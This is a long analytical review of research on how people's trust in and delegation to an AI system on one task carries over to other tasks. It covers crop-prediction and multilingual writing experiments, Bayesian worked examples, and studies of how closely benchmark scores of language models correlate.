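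However, the two tests on the easy crop had no participants in common, and both found that delegation fell by the same amount. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine the p-values of independent tests, gives a combined p-value of about 0.01. This is reasonable evidence that failures on the hard crop lowered delegation of the easy one, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

The unexpected rise has at least as much statistical support as either fall, so it would be inconsistent to accept the falls and dismiss the rise as noise. It comes to 11.8 points in the basic regression and remains significant after the correction, with or without the additional variables. A passage in *Mind the Gap!* (2025), a follow-up by the same group on writing with AI in several languages, leaves out the rise. It describes the experiment as showing that an error in one task reduces trust and delegation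 in the other, which fits the results for the easy crop but not the hard one.

A further weakness is that both results with rare noise rely on the same comparison group, BP_Rare. People in that group delegated 52% of their predictions for the easy crop and 71% for the hard crop, against 46% and 78% in BP_Cont. If BP_Rare happened to contain people who were unusually willing to delegate the easy crop and unusually reluctant to delegate the hard one, that could have produced some of both the fall and the rise. Repeating the experiment with new participants would settle this more convincingly than any further analysis of the same data.

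### How far the crops resemble real tasks

Both crop tasks used the same three weather readings to predict the same quantity, and participants made both decisions on the same occasion. Erlei and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have formed one estimate of how well the AI predicts irrigation in general, which would make spillover between the crops more likely. But spillover does not seem to depend entirely on such similarity. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found that beliefs about an AI's accuracy carry over even between tasks as different as grammar checking and travel planning.

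The participants' expertise was also artificial. They had just been told to watch the wind, which does not make someone an expert in the way that a doctor or a financial adviser is. Real experts may know their own strengths better and so be less swayed by an AI's failures elsewhere. They may also hold firmer views about what a competent system should be able to do. The experiment does not show which of these matters more, and because the AI outperformed nearly everyone on the easy crop, it provides little evidence about experts who are as good as the system or better.

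Erlei and colleagues also made the AI's errors large, averaging 12 units on the easy crop and 15 on the hard one, so that most people would do better than the faulty system. They note that smaller errors might not cause any spillover. They also note that a developer might never release a system with errors this large, but they offer ChatGPT as a counterexample because it reached almost everyone while it was still very inaccurate in some areas. The experiment cannot show how large or noticeable a failure has to be before it affects other tasks.

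Finally, the study varied the type of noise and the type of systematic error together. The AI's errors were moderate and constant where noise was rare, but large and present half the time where noise was continuous. Any difference between the two environments could therefore come from the noise, the AI's errors or their combination. This matters most for the unexpected rise. Erlei and colleagues link it in one place to the AI's moderate, constant errors and in another to an environment that allows many perfect predictions, and their data fit both explanations equally well.

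### Why a failure on the easy crop might raise delegation of the hard one

A plausible explanation for why delegation rose in only one environment is that the difference in the AI's accuracy between the two crops was easier to notice in Compl_Rare. There, the AI was at least 10 units off on the easy crop in most rounds and exactly right on the hard crop in four rounds out of five. In Compl_Cont, about half of its predictions for the easy crop were as good as those for the hard crop, and noise kept nearly all of them from being exactly right.

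In Subst_Rare, people delegated less on the easy crop, even though the AI was usually exactly right on that crop and always wrong on the hard one. Contrast alone would also predict a rise here. People may have compared the AI with different things on the two crops. On the easy crop, participants had a rule and some idea of their own ability, so they could compare the AI with themselves. On the hard crop, they were poor judges of whether they could beat it. When the AI made systematic errors on that crop, even participants who did worse than the AI delegated only about 55% of their predictions, well below the 71% to 78% that people delegated to the best-possible AI. They may instead have judged the AI on the hard crop by comparing it with its performance on the easy one. This explanation fits all four results, but it was devised to fit them, and nobody has tested it on new data.

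In consumer research, Chernev (2007) argues in *Jack of All Trades or Master of One?* that people comparing a set of options expect an advantage in one respect to come with a disadvantage in another. He calls this the zero-sum heuristic. In one experiment, 227 students rated products such as toothpastes that claimed to prevent cavities, whiten teeth, or do both. He found that people rate a specialised product above an all-in-one product on the feature they share, even when that feature is identical. By analogy, participants in the crop study may have taken an AI that failed at the easy crop for a specialist in the hard one.

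The analogy is loose, however. Chernev attributes the effect to comparisons between products that people see together, while each participant in the crop experiment saw only one AI system. His students had only short descriptions, which left quality partly to guesswork, whereas the farmers had seen 30 predictions for each crop. And a belief in specialists should have helped the substitute on the easy crop as much as it helped the complement on the hard one.

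Differences in self-confidence may also have contributed. With the best-possible AI, participants were more confident in their own predictions for the hard crop under rare noise than under continuous noise (2.42 versus 2.08 on a five-point scale), although their predictions under rare noise were slightly worse. Erlei and colleagues suggest that the many rounds without noise made it easier for participants to feel they had found a rule. Overconfident participants keep predictions they should delegate, which would leave more room for delegation to rise under rare noise. But overconfidence does not explain why the AI's failure on the easy crop would increase delegation.

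Evidence is mixed on whether people become less willing to delegate hard tasks to an AI system after it fails at easy ones, as common sense might suggest. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults an AI tool that drew ten diagrams from written prompts. The tool got one, three or five of them wrong, and its errors fell on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success, so higher bids meant greater reliance.

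More errors lowered the average bid, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Bids averaged $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, which was not a significant difference. The sample was large enough to reliably detect a gap of about $0.05, but the study could have missed a smaller one. There was some sign that errors on easy diagrams lowered participants' expectations of what AI could do for them more than errors on hard ones did. Earlier experiments that Anthis and colleagues cite also found that people think a system is less accurate when it fails at easy tasks.

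These results do not test the rise directly. In the diagram study, Anthis and colleagues kept the total number of errors constant, so a tool that did worse on easy diagrams did better on hard ones. In the crop experiment, the AI's record got worse on the easy crop and stayed the same on the hard one. Still, nothing in the diagram study suggests that people rely more on a system because it fails at something easy.

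### Judging unfamiliar items by familiar ones

Participants in the crop experiment could check the AI's record on both tasks, but people can often check only the tasks they understand. *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) studied this situation with 300 participants. Half classified shapes and half classified animals. Some items were familiar, such as circles and cats. Others were obscure animals, such as the markhor, or shapes the researchers had invented, such as the "Pyrangle".

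In each of 30 trials, participants saw a picture, waited three seconds for the AI to name it, and said whether they thought the AI was right. They never learned the correct answer. The simulated AI got 80% of items right in the first ten trials, 20% in the next ten and 80% in the last ten. Each set of ten mixed familiar and unfamiliar items, so participants could notice the AI's decline on the familiar items but had almost no way to detect it on the others. They judged the AI's answers correctly 99.7% of the time for familiar shapes and 90.4% for familiar animals, but only about half the time for unfamiliar items of both kinds.

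In the study by Pareek and colleagues, participants were more likely to agree with the AI about an unfamiliar item when it had just been right about a familiar one. The paper reports odds ratios of 1.62 for shapes and 1.56 for animals. If half of the participants would agree after an error, an odds ratio of 1.62 means that about 62% would agree after a correct answer. The paper's regression coefficients imply ratios of 1.60 for shapes and 1.78 for animals, so the effect for animals may be larger than stated.

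The odds ratios may reflect participants' growing impression of the AI as much as its answer on the item just before. Most of the errors on familiar items came in the middle phase, when the AI was usually wrong and participants trusted it less in general. On a seven-point scale, average trust fell from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals between the first phase and the middle one. Many participants did say afterwards that they had used the familiar items as a guide to the unfamiliar ones.

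This is spillover from tasks that people can judge to tasks that they cannot, and it runs in the usual direction, with failures on easy items lowering reliance on hard ones. It does not violate choice independence, however. Naming a markhor and naming a horse are closely related tasks, and the AI's accuracy fell on both at once, so its performance on familiar items was a useful clue to its performance on unfamiliar ones. Participants also had no other evidence about the unfamiliar items. The farmers had direct evidence about each crop but were still influenced by the other crop, so the crop experiment is stronger evidence of joint evaluation, even though its effects are less certain. Pareek and colleagues warn that judging unfamiliar tasks by familiar ones would mislead people whenever an AI's accuracy differs greatly between the two.

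Before the last phase, four out of five participants also saw a message in which the AI apologised, denied responsibility, promised to do better or announced that its model had been updated. Those who read about an update later reported about 0.7 points more trust than those who saw no message, although the AI's accuracy was the same for everyone. Denial was the least effective of the four messages. People evidently considered more than the number of errors, because an update gave them a reason to think that the AI's earlier failures no longer predicted what it would do next.

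## Do impressions of a language model carry over from one task to the next?

In the crop experiment, participants saw the AI's record on both crops before making any decisions. With a language model, people more often finish one task, form an impression and then move on to another. Erlei and Gadiraju studied this sequence with Shreyan Biswas in two later experiments. In the first, people worked with a real language model whose quality the researchers did not control. In the second, the researchers scripted every answer the assistant gave, so they knew exactly how often it was right.

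### Writing in English after Spanish

In *Mind the Gap!*, bilingual writers each wrote two advertisements for the World Wildlife Fund with help from an AI assistant, one in English and one in Spanish. Language models tend to perform better in English, so a writer who begins in Spanish may form a worse impression of the assistant. If writers judged each language separately, that impression would not change how much they later used the assistant in English.

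Sixteen writers began in English and 16 in Spanish. Half of each group had English as their first language and half had Spanish. All of them worked in jobs that involve writing, such as teaching, journalism or translation, and the most persuasive ads earned bonuses of £4 to £10. Another 32 writers wrote a single ad without the assistant, half of them in each language. (The paper gives the total as 48 writers, but these groups add up to 64, which matches the 96 ads it reports.)

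The assistant ran on a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Writers could ask it to draft new text, rewrite a passage using one of six preset persuasion methods, or continue a sentence by a few words. The researchers concentrated on the drafting feature, which was the most popular and followed the writers' own instructions. On a three-turn instruction-following test, the model scored 75%, 66% and 57% in English, against 43%, 44% and 42% in Spanish. On a paraphrasing test, it did about equally well in both languages.

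Writers who began in English used the drafting feature a total of 28 times on their English ads. Those who had already written in Spanish used it 10 times, or 64% less (p = 0.04). The averages were 1.8 and 0.6 uses per writer, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the test statistic, is roughly 0.1 to 2.2 uses. Fewer writers in the Spanish-first group tried the feature at all, so a few heavy users in the other group can't explain the whole difference.

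The researchers also measured how similar the finished ads were to the AI's text, using software that represents a passage's meaning as a list of numbers. English ads by the English-first writers were 14.7% more similar to the AI's text than those by the Spanish-first writers. This agrees with the counts, but the researchers give no significance test for it.

The evidence for the reverse order, English then Spanish, is weaker. Writers who began in English used the drafting feature more on their Spanish ads than writers who began in Spanish (p = 0.017). That p-value is smaller than the one for English, but the two groups' Spanish ads differed by only 1% in their similarity to the AI's text. Those who began in English seem to have asked for more drafts without keeping noticeably more of them. The researchers conclude that beginning in English had either no effect or a moderately positive effect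 on later use in Spanish.

### What the order of the languages can show

Both results come from the same two groups of writers, and the English-first group used the drafting feature more in both languages. Some of this could be a difference in taste. Write g for how much more the English-first writers liked the feature to begin with, a for the fall in English use that Spanish experience causes, and b for the rise in Spanish use that English experience causes. Then

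gap in English = g + a

gap in Spanish = g + b

Two measured gaps cannot determine three unknowns. A difference in taste would produce both gaps even if a and b were zero. The p-values account for chance in how the writers were divided, but a single unlucky division would produce both results, so the second does little to confirm the first. The English-first writers also wrote longer ads in both languages, averaging 243 words against 183 in English and 194 against 159 in Spanish. The extra drafting may have lengthened their ads, or the two groups may have differed from the start.

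Tiredness and the option of translating one's first ad are less likely explanations. Either would reduce use of the feature in whichever language came second, but writers used the feature more in Spanish when Spanish came second.

Even if the order of the languages caused the gaps, the quality of the Spanish drafts may not be the reason. Every writer got the same model, and nobody scored the drafts the writers received. The test scores make it likely that the Spanish drafts were worse, but writers who began in Spanish may have got used to working alone and carried that habit over to the English ad, without judging the AI's English. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving some writers a better Spanish model than others, then comparing how they worked in English.

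### Did it make the ads less persuasive?

In a second experiment, 720 people living in the US each read one text in their native language and divided £1.50 between themselves and the WWF. The texts were ads by the two groups of bilingual writers, ads by unassisted writers, ads by the model alone, and the charity's own mission statement. The readers gave £518 in total, or about 72 pence each. The English ads raised similar amounts whichever language their writers had begun in, and so did the Spanish ads.

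This does not show that using the assistant less is harmless, because donations hardly responded to the text. The ads generally did no better than the mission statement, so slightly worse writing could not be expected to lower donations. The one exception was that 31% of people who read ads by unassisted writers gave nothing, compared with 16% of those who read the mission statement (p = 0.026). But this was one of many possible comparisons between nine groups, so it is only weak evidence that the assistant helped.

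### A scripted assistant with three jobs

In a 2026 experiment, Biswas and colleagues had 240 US adults do three tasks with the same simulated assistant, with ten trials per task (7,200 trials in all). Participants judged whether sentences were grammatically correct, planned a one-day trip, and answered everyday questions about pictures. The researchers set the assistant to be right on 30% of the grammar trials, 60% of the travel trials and 90% of the picture questions. Each task came first, second and third equally often.

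Before each task, participants estimated how likely the AI was to get the next trial right, on a scale from 0 to 100. We call this estimate their opening belief. They gave a new estimate after each of the ten trials, and the last one is their closing belief. On each trial, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer for them. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, even if they had not delegated, so every participant could tell whether the AI was right on all ten trials of every task.

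An accuracy of 30% is unusually poor for the grammar task, which had only two possible answers. Guessing at random would be right half the time, and always choosing the opposite of the AI's answer would be right 70% of the time. Biswas and colleagues ranked the three tasks by how well language models do on published tests, but did not intend the percentages to match any real system. Participants do not seem to have expected this ranking. Among people with the same closing belief on the previous task, opening beliefs for the three tasks differed by less than 3 points on average.

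### How much of a belief carries over

The main analysis predicts a participant's opening belief on the second or third task from their closing belief on the task before. In simplified form:

opening belief = β × previous closing belief + task + position + person

The task terms allow for people being more optimistic about some tasks than others, and the position terms allow for beliefs changing as the session goes on. The last term allows for some people being more optimistic in general. β would be 0 if people started afresh with each task and 1 if they carried over the whole of any difference in belief. Each of the 240 people had two usable tasks, which gave 480 observations.

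The main estimate of β is 0.296, so a closing belief 10 points higher on one task predicts an opening belief 3.0 points higher on the next. Other estimates in the appendix are very different. The table shows each estimate as the change in opening belief associated with a 10-point increase in the predictor, with confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Predictor and method | Change in next opening belief | 95% confidence interval |
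|---|---|---|
| Closing belief, headline model | 3.0 points | 2.1 to 3.8 |
| Closing belief, pooled model | 4.3 points | 3.4 to 5.2 |
| Closing belief, participant fixed effects | 0.4 points | −0.6 to 1.4 |
| AI's actual accuracy on the previous task | 0.9 points | 0.4 to 1.3 |

In the pooled model, only the margin of error reflects the fact that pairs of observations come from the same person. The headline model partly adjusts for stable differences between people, and the fixed-effects model removes them entirely. The estimate falls from 4.3 in the pooled model to 3.0 in the headline model and 0.4 in the fixed-effects model.

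### Carry-over or general optimism?

The first two estimates could arise without any carryover if people differ in how optimistic they are about AI. Suppose one participant starts every task with a belief of 75 and another starts every task with a belief of 65. After ten grammar trials on which the AI mostly fails, the first participant's belief has fallen to 60 and the second's to 40. They then start the travel task at 75 and 65 again. A regression would show a positive relationship between closing belief on the grammar task and opening belief on the travel task, because the first participant is higher on both, even though neither participant let the grammar task affect their view of the travel task.

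The experiment contains direct evidence of such differences. Before the tasks began, participants answered questions about how readily they trust automation in general. Each extra point on this five-point scale predicted an opening belief about 8 points higher. Biswas and colleagues checked whether individual differences explained the carry-over, and the estimate stayed at 0.297. But they accounted only for AI literacy and how much participants enjoy thinking, and left out general trust in automation, which predicted opening beliefs more strongly than either.

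The headline model adjusts for each person's general optimism, but this does not solve the problem. The adjustment assumes that general optimism is unrelated to the predictor, whereas optimists tend to have both higher closing beliefs and higher opening beliefs. Two observations per person also provide little information for identifying the optimists.

The fixed-effects model compares each person only with themselves, so general optimism, which affects all of a person's beliefs equally, drops out. It tests whether people who ended the second task with a higher belief than they ended the first also began the third with a higher belief than they began the second. The coefficient is 0.041 (p = 0.414), so the data show no clear carry-over within individuals.

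However, this estimate is probably too low. Suppose something temporary, such as an impressive tutorial, raises a person's opening belief on the second task by 20 points. Some of that increase remains after the ten trials and raises their closing belief. By the third task, the tutorial's effect has gone, and their opening belief is back at its usual level. Between the two comparisons, their closing belief has risen while their opening belief has fallen. This pattern lowers the model's estimate of carry-over, although it only reflects a temporary influence wearing off.

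With two observations per person, the size of this bias is approximately

−k × s² ÷ V

where s² is the variance of temporary influences on the opening belief, k is the share of them that survives into the closing belief, and V is the variance of the difference between a person's two closing beliefs. The paper does not give these quantities. For illustration, if half of each temporary influence survives, a typical influence is 15 points and the difference between the two closing beliefs has a standard deviation of 30, the bias is −0.125. The true coefficient would then be about 0.17 instead of 0.04. Random error in people's ratings would pull the estimate further towards zero. The fixed-effects result therefore does not show that beliefs start afresh, but it does show that the headline figure depends heavily on comparisons between different people.

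### What randomising the order adds

The last estimate in the table uses the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task instead of the participant's belief about it. Biswas and colleagues randomized the order of the tasks, so this accuracy does not depend on how optimistic a participant is. Some people starting the travel task had just seen the AI get 30% of grammar trials right, while others had seen it get 90% of visual questions right, and both groups should be about equally optimistic in general. The estimate of 0.9 points for every 10 points of accuracy is therefore the best evidence in the experiment that the previous task itself affected beliefs.

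The study cannot show that accuracy was the reason, because the assistant was always worst at grammar and always best at visual questions. People may have come away from the visual questions with a better opinion of the AI because it was right more often or because they find it impressive when a machine understands pictures. Biswas and colleagues say they tied each task to one level of accuracy because they needed to observe the same person at several levels. But they could have done that and still varied which task got which level, so that some participants saw an AI that was excellent at grammar and poor at visual questions.

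The design may also make this estimate too low. Everyone saw all three levels of accuracy, so for people starting their third task, a bad second task always followed a better first one. Anyone who does the travel task third, straight after grammar, has already seen the AI do well on the visual questions. If that earlier impression lasts, it partly cancels the effect of the grammar task. Half the observations come from third tasks. Comparing only people starting their second task would avoid the problem.

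When Biswas and colleagues put accuracy and closing belief into the same statistical model, accuracy no longer predicts the next opening belief (0.2 points for every 10 points of accuracy, p = 0.459). They infer that performance matters only through the impression it leaves. This is plausible, but the statistical model is a poor test of it. Among people with the same closing belief, those who saw the AI do badly are likely to be more optimistic, since they reached the same opinion on worse evidence. More optimistic people would also start the next task with higher beliefs, which would hide any separate effect of accuracy.

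### From belief to delegation

Participants who thought the AI more accurate delegated more. Believing the AI was 10 percentage points more likely to be right went with about 20% higher odds of delegating (the regression coefficient is 1.819 in log-odds for a move from 0 to 1 in the believed probability that the AI is right). For someone who delegates half the time, that means delegating about 4.5 percentage points more often.

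Combining this with the accuracy estimate gives a rough idea of how much a failure on one task would change delegation on the next. Biswas and colleagues did not publish this calculation. The largest difference in accuracy between two tasks was 60 points, between grammar and visual questions, so the expected difference in the next opening belief is

60 × 0.088 ≈ 5.3 points

The second regression measures belief from 0 to 1, so 5.3 points become 0.053:

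0.053 × 1.819 ≈ 0.096 log-odds

Near 50%, a small change in log-odds changes the probability by about a quarter as much:

0.096 × 0.25 ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points

The first step assumes that the regression measured accuracy in percentage points. The paper describes accuracy as a proportion, but the coefficient and its standard error would then be implausibly small for beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100.

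An effect of about 2 percentage points is small compared with the 11-point falls in the crop experiment, or the 6 to 8 points in that study's regressions. It would be even smaller for people who seldom delegate, at about 1.5 points for a delegation rate of 20%, because a given change in log-odds changes probability most at 50%. Many participants probably delegated much less than half the time, since Biswas and colleagues plot predicted delegation against belief on a scale that ends at 40%.

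The effect is also small under the headline estimate. A closing belief 10 points higher would raise the next opening belief by 3.0 points and delegation by at most 1.3 percentage points. Even a 30-point difference in closing belief would change delegation by only about 4 percentage points.

All of these figures are quite uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the accuracy coefficient alone allows anything from about 1 to 4 percentage points in the main calculation. The link between belief and delegation is a correlation, since nobody assigned people their beliefs at random. It fell only from 1.82 to 1.76 when Biswas and colleagues accounted for general trust in automation, but other differences between people could still contribute. The link also varied by task: it was 2.1 log-odds for grammar, 1.4 for travel and 1.2 for visual questions.

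The calculation may also miss part of the effect, because it counts only changes in delegation that are explained by changes in people's stated beliefs. In one half of the crop experiment, delegation fell without a clear change in beliefs about accuracy. The same could have happened here if a bad grammar session made people more cautious about the assistant without changing their estimate of its accuracy. Measuring delegation on the first trial of the second task, before any new feedback, would be a more direct test.

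Confidence in one's own ability had the opposite association. In a statistical model that included both, the coefficient was 1.92 for belief in the AI and −1.54 for self-confidence.

### Slow learning within a task

A carried-over impression does less harm if people quickly correct it on the new task. Biswas and colleagues therefore compared how much participants changed their beliefs after each trial with how much they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining a prior belief with new evidence. How much a belief should change depends on how firmly the person held it beforehand.

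To measure firmness, the researchers asked participants before each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer turned out to be right, and what they would believe if it turned out to be wrong. The closer together the two answers, the firmer the belief. The model expresses firmness as a number n of imaginary earlier trials. Someone who puts the AI at 70% and would move to 73% after a correct answer or 63% after a wrong one is acting as if they had already seen nine trials. After the t-th real trial, the belief should move by

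(result − expected accuracy) ÷ (n + t)

where the result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the expected accuracy is the Bayesian estimate just before the trial.

Participants updated their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as this formula implies. The estimated ratio of actual to Bayesian change was 0.52 in the strictest analysis and between 0.47 and 0.49 in the others. Psychologists call this pattern conservatism and have found it in many studies unrelated to AI.

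Suppose a participant starts the grammar task believing the AI is 70% accurate, and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen ten trials. The AI then gets three of ten right. Bayes' rule would lower the belief to 50%. A participant who moves half as far ends at 60%, twice the AI's true accuracy. A second participant, whose earlier experience with the AI was worse, might start at 60% instead. After the same ten trials, the two participants would still differ by 5 points if both followed Bayes' rule, and by 7.5 points if both moved half as far. Direct evidence weakens an impression from an earlier task, but on these assumptions it takes many more than ten trials to remove it.

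The ratio of one half depends on how well participants' hypothetical answers reflected how firmly they held their beliefs. People may have exaggerated how much a single answer would sway them, and they would then appear slow to learn only because their beliefs moved less than they had predicted. Many also gave answers that made no sense as probabilities, such as expecting to think less of the AI after it had been right. The strictest analysis could therefore use only 3,430 updates, while the others used up to 6,560 by applying looser rules or assuming a value for n. Errors in n would also make the ratio look smaller than it is. Participants probably did learn slowly, since the methods gave similar results, but not necessarily at exactly half the proper speed.

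### Other studies of language models and AI agents

Earlier work on what people expect from AI also suggests that they form a general impression of a system. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that infers a person's ability from their answers, to describe what people believe about the abilities of AI agents, other people and themselves. Participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after they had seen evidence that they were not. They also failed to form a full picture of each agent's strengths and weaknesses. If people believe this, there is no reason to expect them to judge an assistant afresh when it moves from grammar to travel.

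*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which Vafa and colleagues asked people to guess how an agent would do on one task after seeing how it did on another. People predicted well when the agent was human and poorly when it was a language model. In another 2024 experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux found that people assume tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for a language model. Both experiments used questions with factual answers. The results suggest that people carry impressions from one task to another based on what they know of other people, rather than raising or lowering their opinion of the AI equally for every task.

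*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) seems at first to show that impressions do not carry over. In its experiment, 20 participants used OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent, for five tasks and rated each one. Trust averaged 3.85 to 3.95 on three advisory or low-stakes tasks but only 3.10 when the agent drafted an email, and the difference between tasks was statistically significant (p = 0.003). Participants' wish to approve the agent's actions before it acted varied even more, averaging 4.65 for the email and 2.50 to 2.85 for those three tasks. *Assistant or Actor?* concludes that people calibrate trust for each task and not for the agent as a whole.

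These ratings vary by task, as do the answers in surveys of what people would delegate, and this variation is compatible with joint judgement. The ratings may also reflect the consequences of a mistake more than the agent's ability. A person can expect an agent to write a good email and still want to read it before it goes out under their name.

Anthis and colleagues take their diagram study as a sign that people are not averse to uneven performance in that setting. But the tool did only one kind of task, so the study does not show whether a poor diagram would make someone less willing to let the same system write a letter.

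## Is it a mistake to judge an AI's functions jointly?

Much of the research on spillover treats it as a bias, but whether it is one depends on how much the user already knows about the AI's performance on the task at hand. The AI's record on other tasks should not matter if the user knows how well it does this one, but otherwise that record may be some of the best evidence they have.

### The case for judging each task separately

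If a user already knows that an assistant corrects letters well, seeing it plan a trip badly gives them no reason to correct their letters themselves. Failures often have causes specific to one task, and people may misjudge which tasks share a cause. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) sorted 37 benchmarks (standard tests) by the human abilities they seem to measure and compared the results of more than 80 models. Abilities that are similar in people, such as text reasoning and common-sense reasoning, were not necessarily correlated in the models.

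Joint judgement can even make a better system perform worse in use. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, give an example with two models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model do arithmetic well may conclude that it can do all mathematics and give it single-variable problems too. That user will then see more wrong answers than someone who gives the first model only arithmetic.

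### The case for judging them jointly

Users rarely know how accurate an assistant is at a given task. They have seen a few results, may not know which were right, and may be using a version that has changed since. The assistant's functions often depend on the same underlying model, trained on the same data by the same company, and a weakness in any of these could affect several functions. A bad itinerary is then evidence about how well the assistant corrects grammar, and ignoring it wastes information. Vafa and colleagues make the related point that people may generalise from one question to another simply because they have joint beliefs about both and update them by Bayes' rule.

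A worked example shows how much weight such evidence deserves. Suppose a user has never tried an assistant on task A or task B. From experience with similar assistants, they expect it to get 70% right on each, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so about two thirds of such assistants should score between 55% and 85%. They also know that assistants better at one task tend to be better at the other, with a correlation of 0.6. The user then watches the assistant attempt B ten times, and it succeeds only four times.

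Ten attempts are a noisy measure. For an assistant that is right 70% of the time, the variance of a ten-attempt score is 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 10 = 0.021. The variance between assistants is 0.15² = 0.0225. The result on B therefore deserves a weight of

0.0225 ÷ (0.0225 + 0.021) ≈ 0.52

The result was 30 points below what the user expected, so their estimate for B should fall by about 15.5 points. Accuracy varies equally on the two tasks, so the estimate for A should fall by 0.6 points for each point that B falls:

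0.6 × 15.5 ≈ 9.3 points

The user now expects the AI to get 60.7% right on A without having seen it attempt A. If they could get 65% right themselves, they should stop delegating A.

Now suppose the user watches 30 attempts at A, and 27 succeed. The record on B has left a variance of about 0.0183 in the user's estimate for A, and the noise in 30 attempts is 0.21 ÷ 30 = 0.007. The new evidence gets a weight of 0.0183 ÷ (0.0183 + 0.007) ≈ 0.723, which gives

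60.7 + 0.723 × (90 − 60.7) ≈ 81.9%

A user who had never seen the assistant attempt B would have estimated 85.3% from the same 30 attempts at A, so the bad record on B now changes the estimate by only about 3 percentage points. The table shows how this difference shrinks as the user sees more attempts at A, assuming 90% of them succeed.

| Attempts at A | Estimate for A, B never seen | Estimate for A after B's bad record | Difference |
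|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 60.7% | 9.3 points |
| 10 | 80.3% | 74.3% | 6.0 points |
| 30 | 85.3% | 81.9% | 3.4 points |
| 100 | 88.3% | 87.0% | 1.3 points |

These figures are approximate because the method treats uncertainty as a bell curve, although accuracy cannot exceed 100%. With or without this approximation, it is reasonable to judge an AI on one task by its performance on others early on, but that performance should carry less weight as direct evidence accumulates.

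The first drop also depends on the correlation and on what the user expected of B. If the correlation were 0.2, the drop would be about 3 points, and if it were zero, there would be no drop. If the user knew that assistants typically get 40% of B right, four successes in ten would be an ordinary result and would give them no reason to change their estimate of A.

This makes the spillover in the crop experiment harder to justify, because participants had 30 rounds of direct evidence on each crop. Some spillover would still be reasonable. In the example, a 40% record over 30 attempts at B would lower the estimate for A by about 5 points even after 30 attempts at A. But participants saw the size of every error, which is more informative than whether an answer was right, so the spillover should have been smaller than in the example.

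### When a full reset is rational

Biswas and colleagues expect rational users to reset their beliefs when they move to a new task, because an AI system's performance may vary between tasks. But performance can vary between tasks and still be correlated. In the example above, an assistant's accuracies on the two tasks typically differ by about 11 points, yet a bad record on one should still lower a user's estimate for the other. Until users have direct evidence about the new task, a full reset is right only if the record on the old task doesn't help predict performance on the new one.

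The amount of carry-over in their experiment could therefore be reasonable. When accuracy varies equally on both tasks, believing the AI is 10 points more accurate on the first should raise the estimate for the second by 10 times the correlation. Their headline estimate of 3 points would be exactly right for someone who believed the correlation was 0.3. The more trustworthy estimate, based on the AI's actual accuracy, was 0.9 points for every 10, compared with 3.1 after ten attempts in the example with a correlation of 0.6. By that standard, participants carried over too little, although slow learning on the first task would explain part of the shortfall.

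Carrying beliefs over from one task to the next probably did make participants' estimates worse in this experiment, because the assistant's best task could only be followed by a worse one and its worst task by a better one. But participants did not know this, so their estimates could have been sensible even if they were wrong. Whether they made a mistake depends on how closely related they had reason to think the AI's abilities were.

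### How closely related AI abilities are

Researchers study this by comparing many models on many benchmarks, often using factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying abilities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed scores from a public leaderboard in July 2026. The main sample contained 96 model configurations (each a model with a particular setting) with scores on all 12 benchmarks, which ranged from graduate-level science to banking workflows. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and Zhu found only one factor using the standard tests.

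*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. It used data from the same leaderboard operator, so the two results are not fully independent. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites two earlier studies with somewhat lower average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73.

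Zhu also tested whether a model's other scores predict how it does on a benchmark left out of the calculation. For four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, the average of a model's other scores was a better predictor than release timing and scale alone, explaining 77% of the variation between models compared with 46%. However, the scores used for the prediction included the other three work-like benchmarks, which made the prediction easier.

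These correlations probably overstate what a user can infer about a current assistant. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that later models are better than early ones at everything, which inflates correlations across a sample that spans several years. A user who knows their assistant is new has already taken most of that into account. They need to know how closely abilities correlate among models of about the same age.

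The evidence is uncertain. When Zhu adjusted the scores for release date, the largest factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the change runs from a 33-point fall to a 5-point rise, so its size is unclear. Kearns, whose results Zhu summarises, adjusted for model scale instead, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

Krakauer compared models released within the same period on four benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.90 among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 0.73 among seven from the following months, and 0.43 among four released from September 2024 onwards. The decline might mean that newer models are more specialised, but four models are too few to establish this.

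A correlation of 0.6 is therefore a plausible assumption for two broad abilities of current models, although none of these studies measured it for grammar and trip planning. With correlations from 0.4 to 0.7, the initial drop in the worked example would be about 6 to 11 points.

The content of the tasks also matters. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a general factor in models' test scores, but it did not fully explain how the tests were related. Scores on a broad knowledge test and a school mathematics test were more closely related than the general factor would predict, probably because both tests contain mathematical questions. The relationship between a common-sense test and a truthfulness test was weaker than predicted. Users should therefore rely more on an AI's performance on one task to judge it on another when both need the same skills, provided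 they can tell which tasks do.

### Why a high correlation doesn't make a model good at everything

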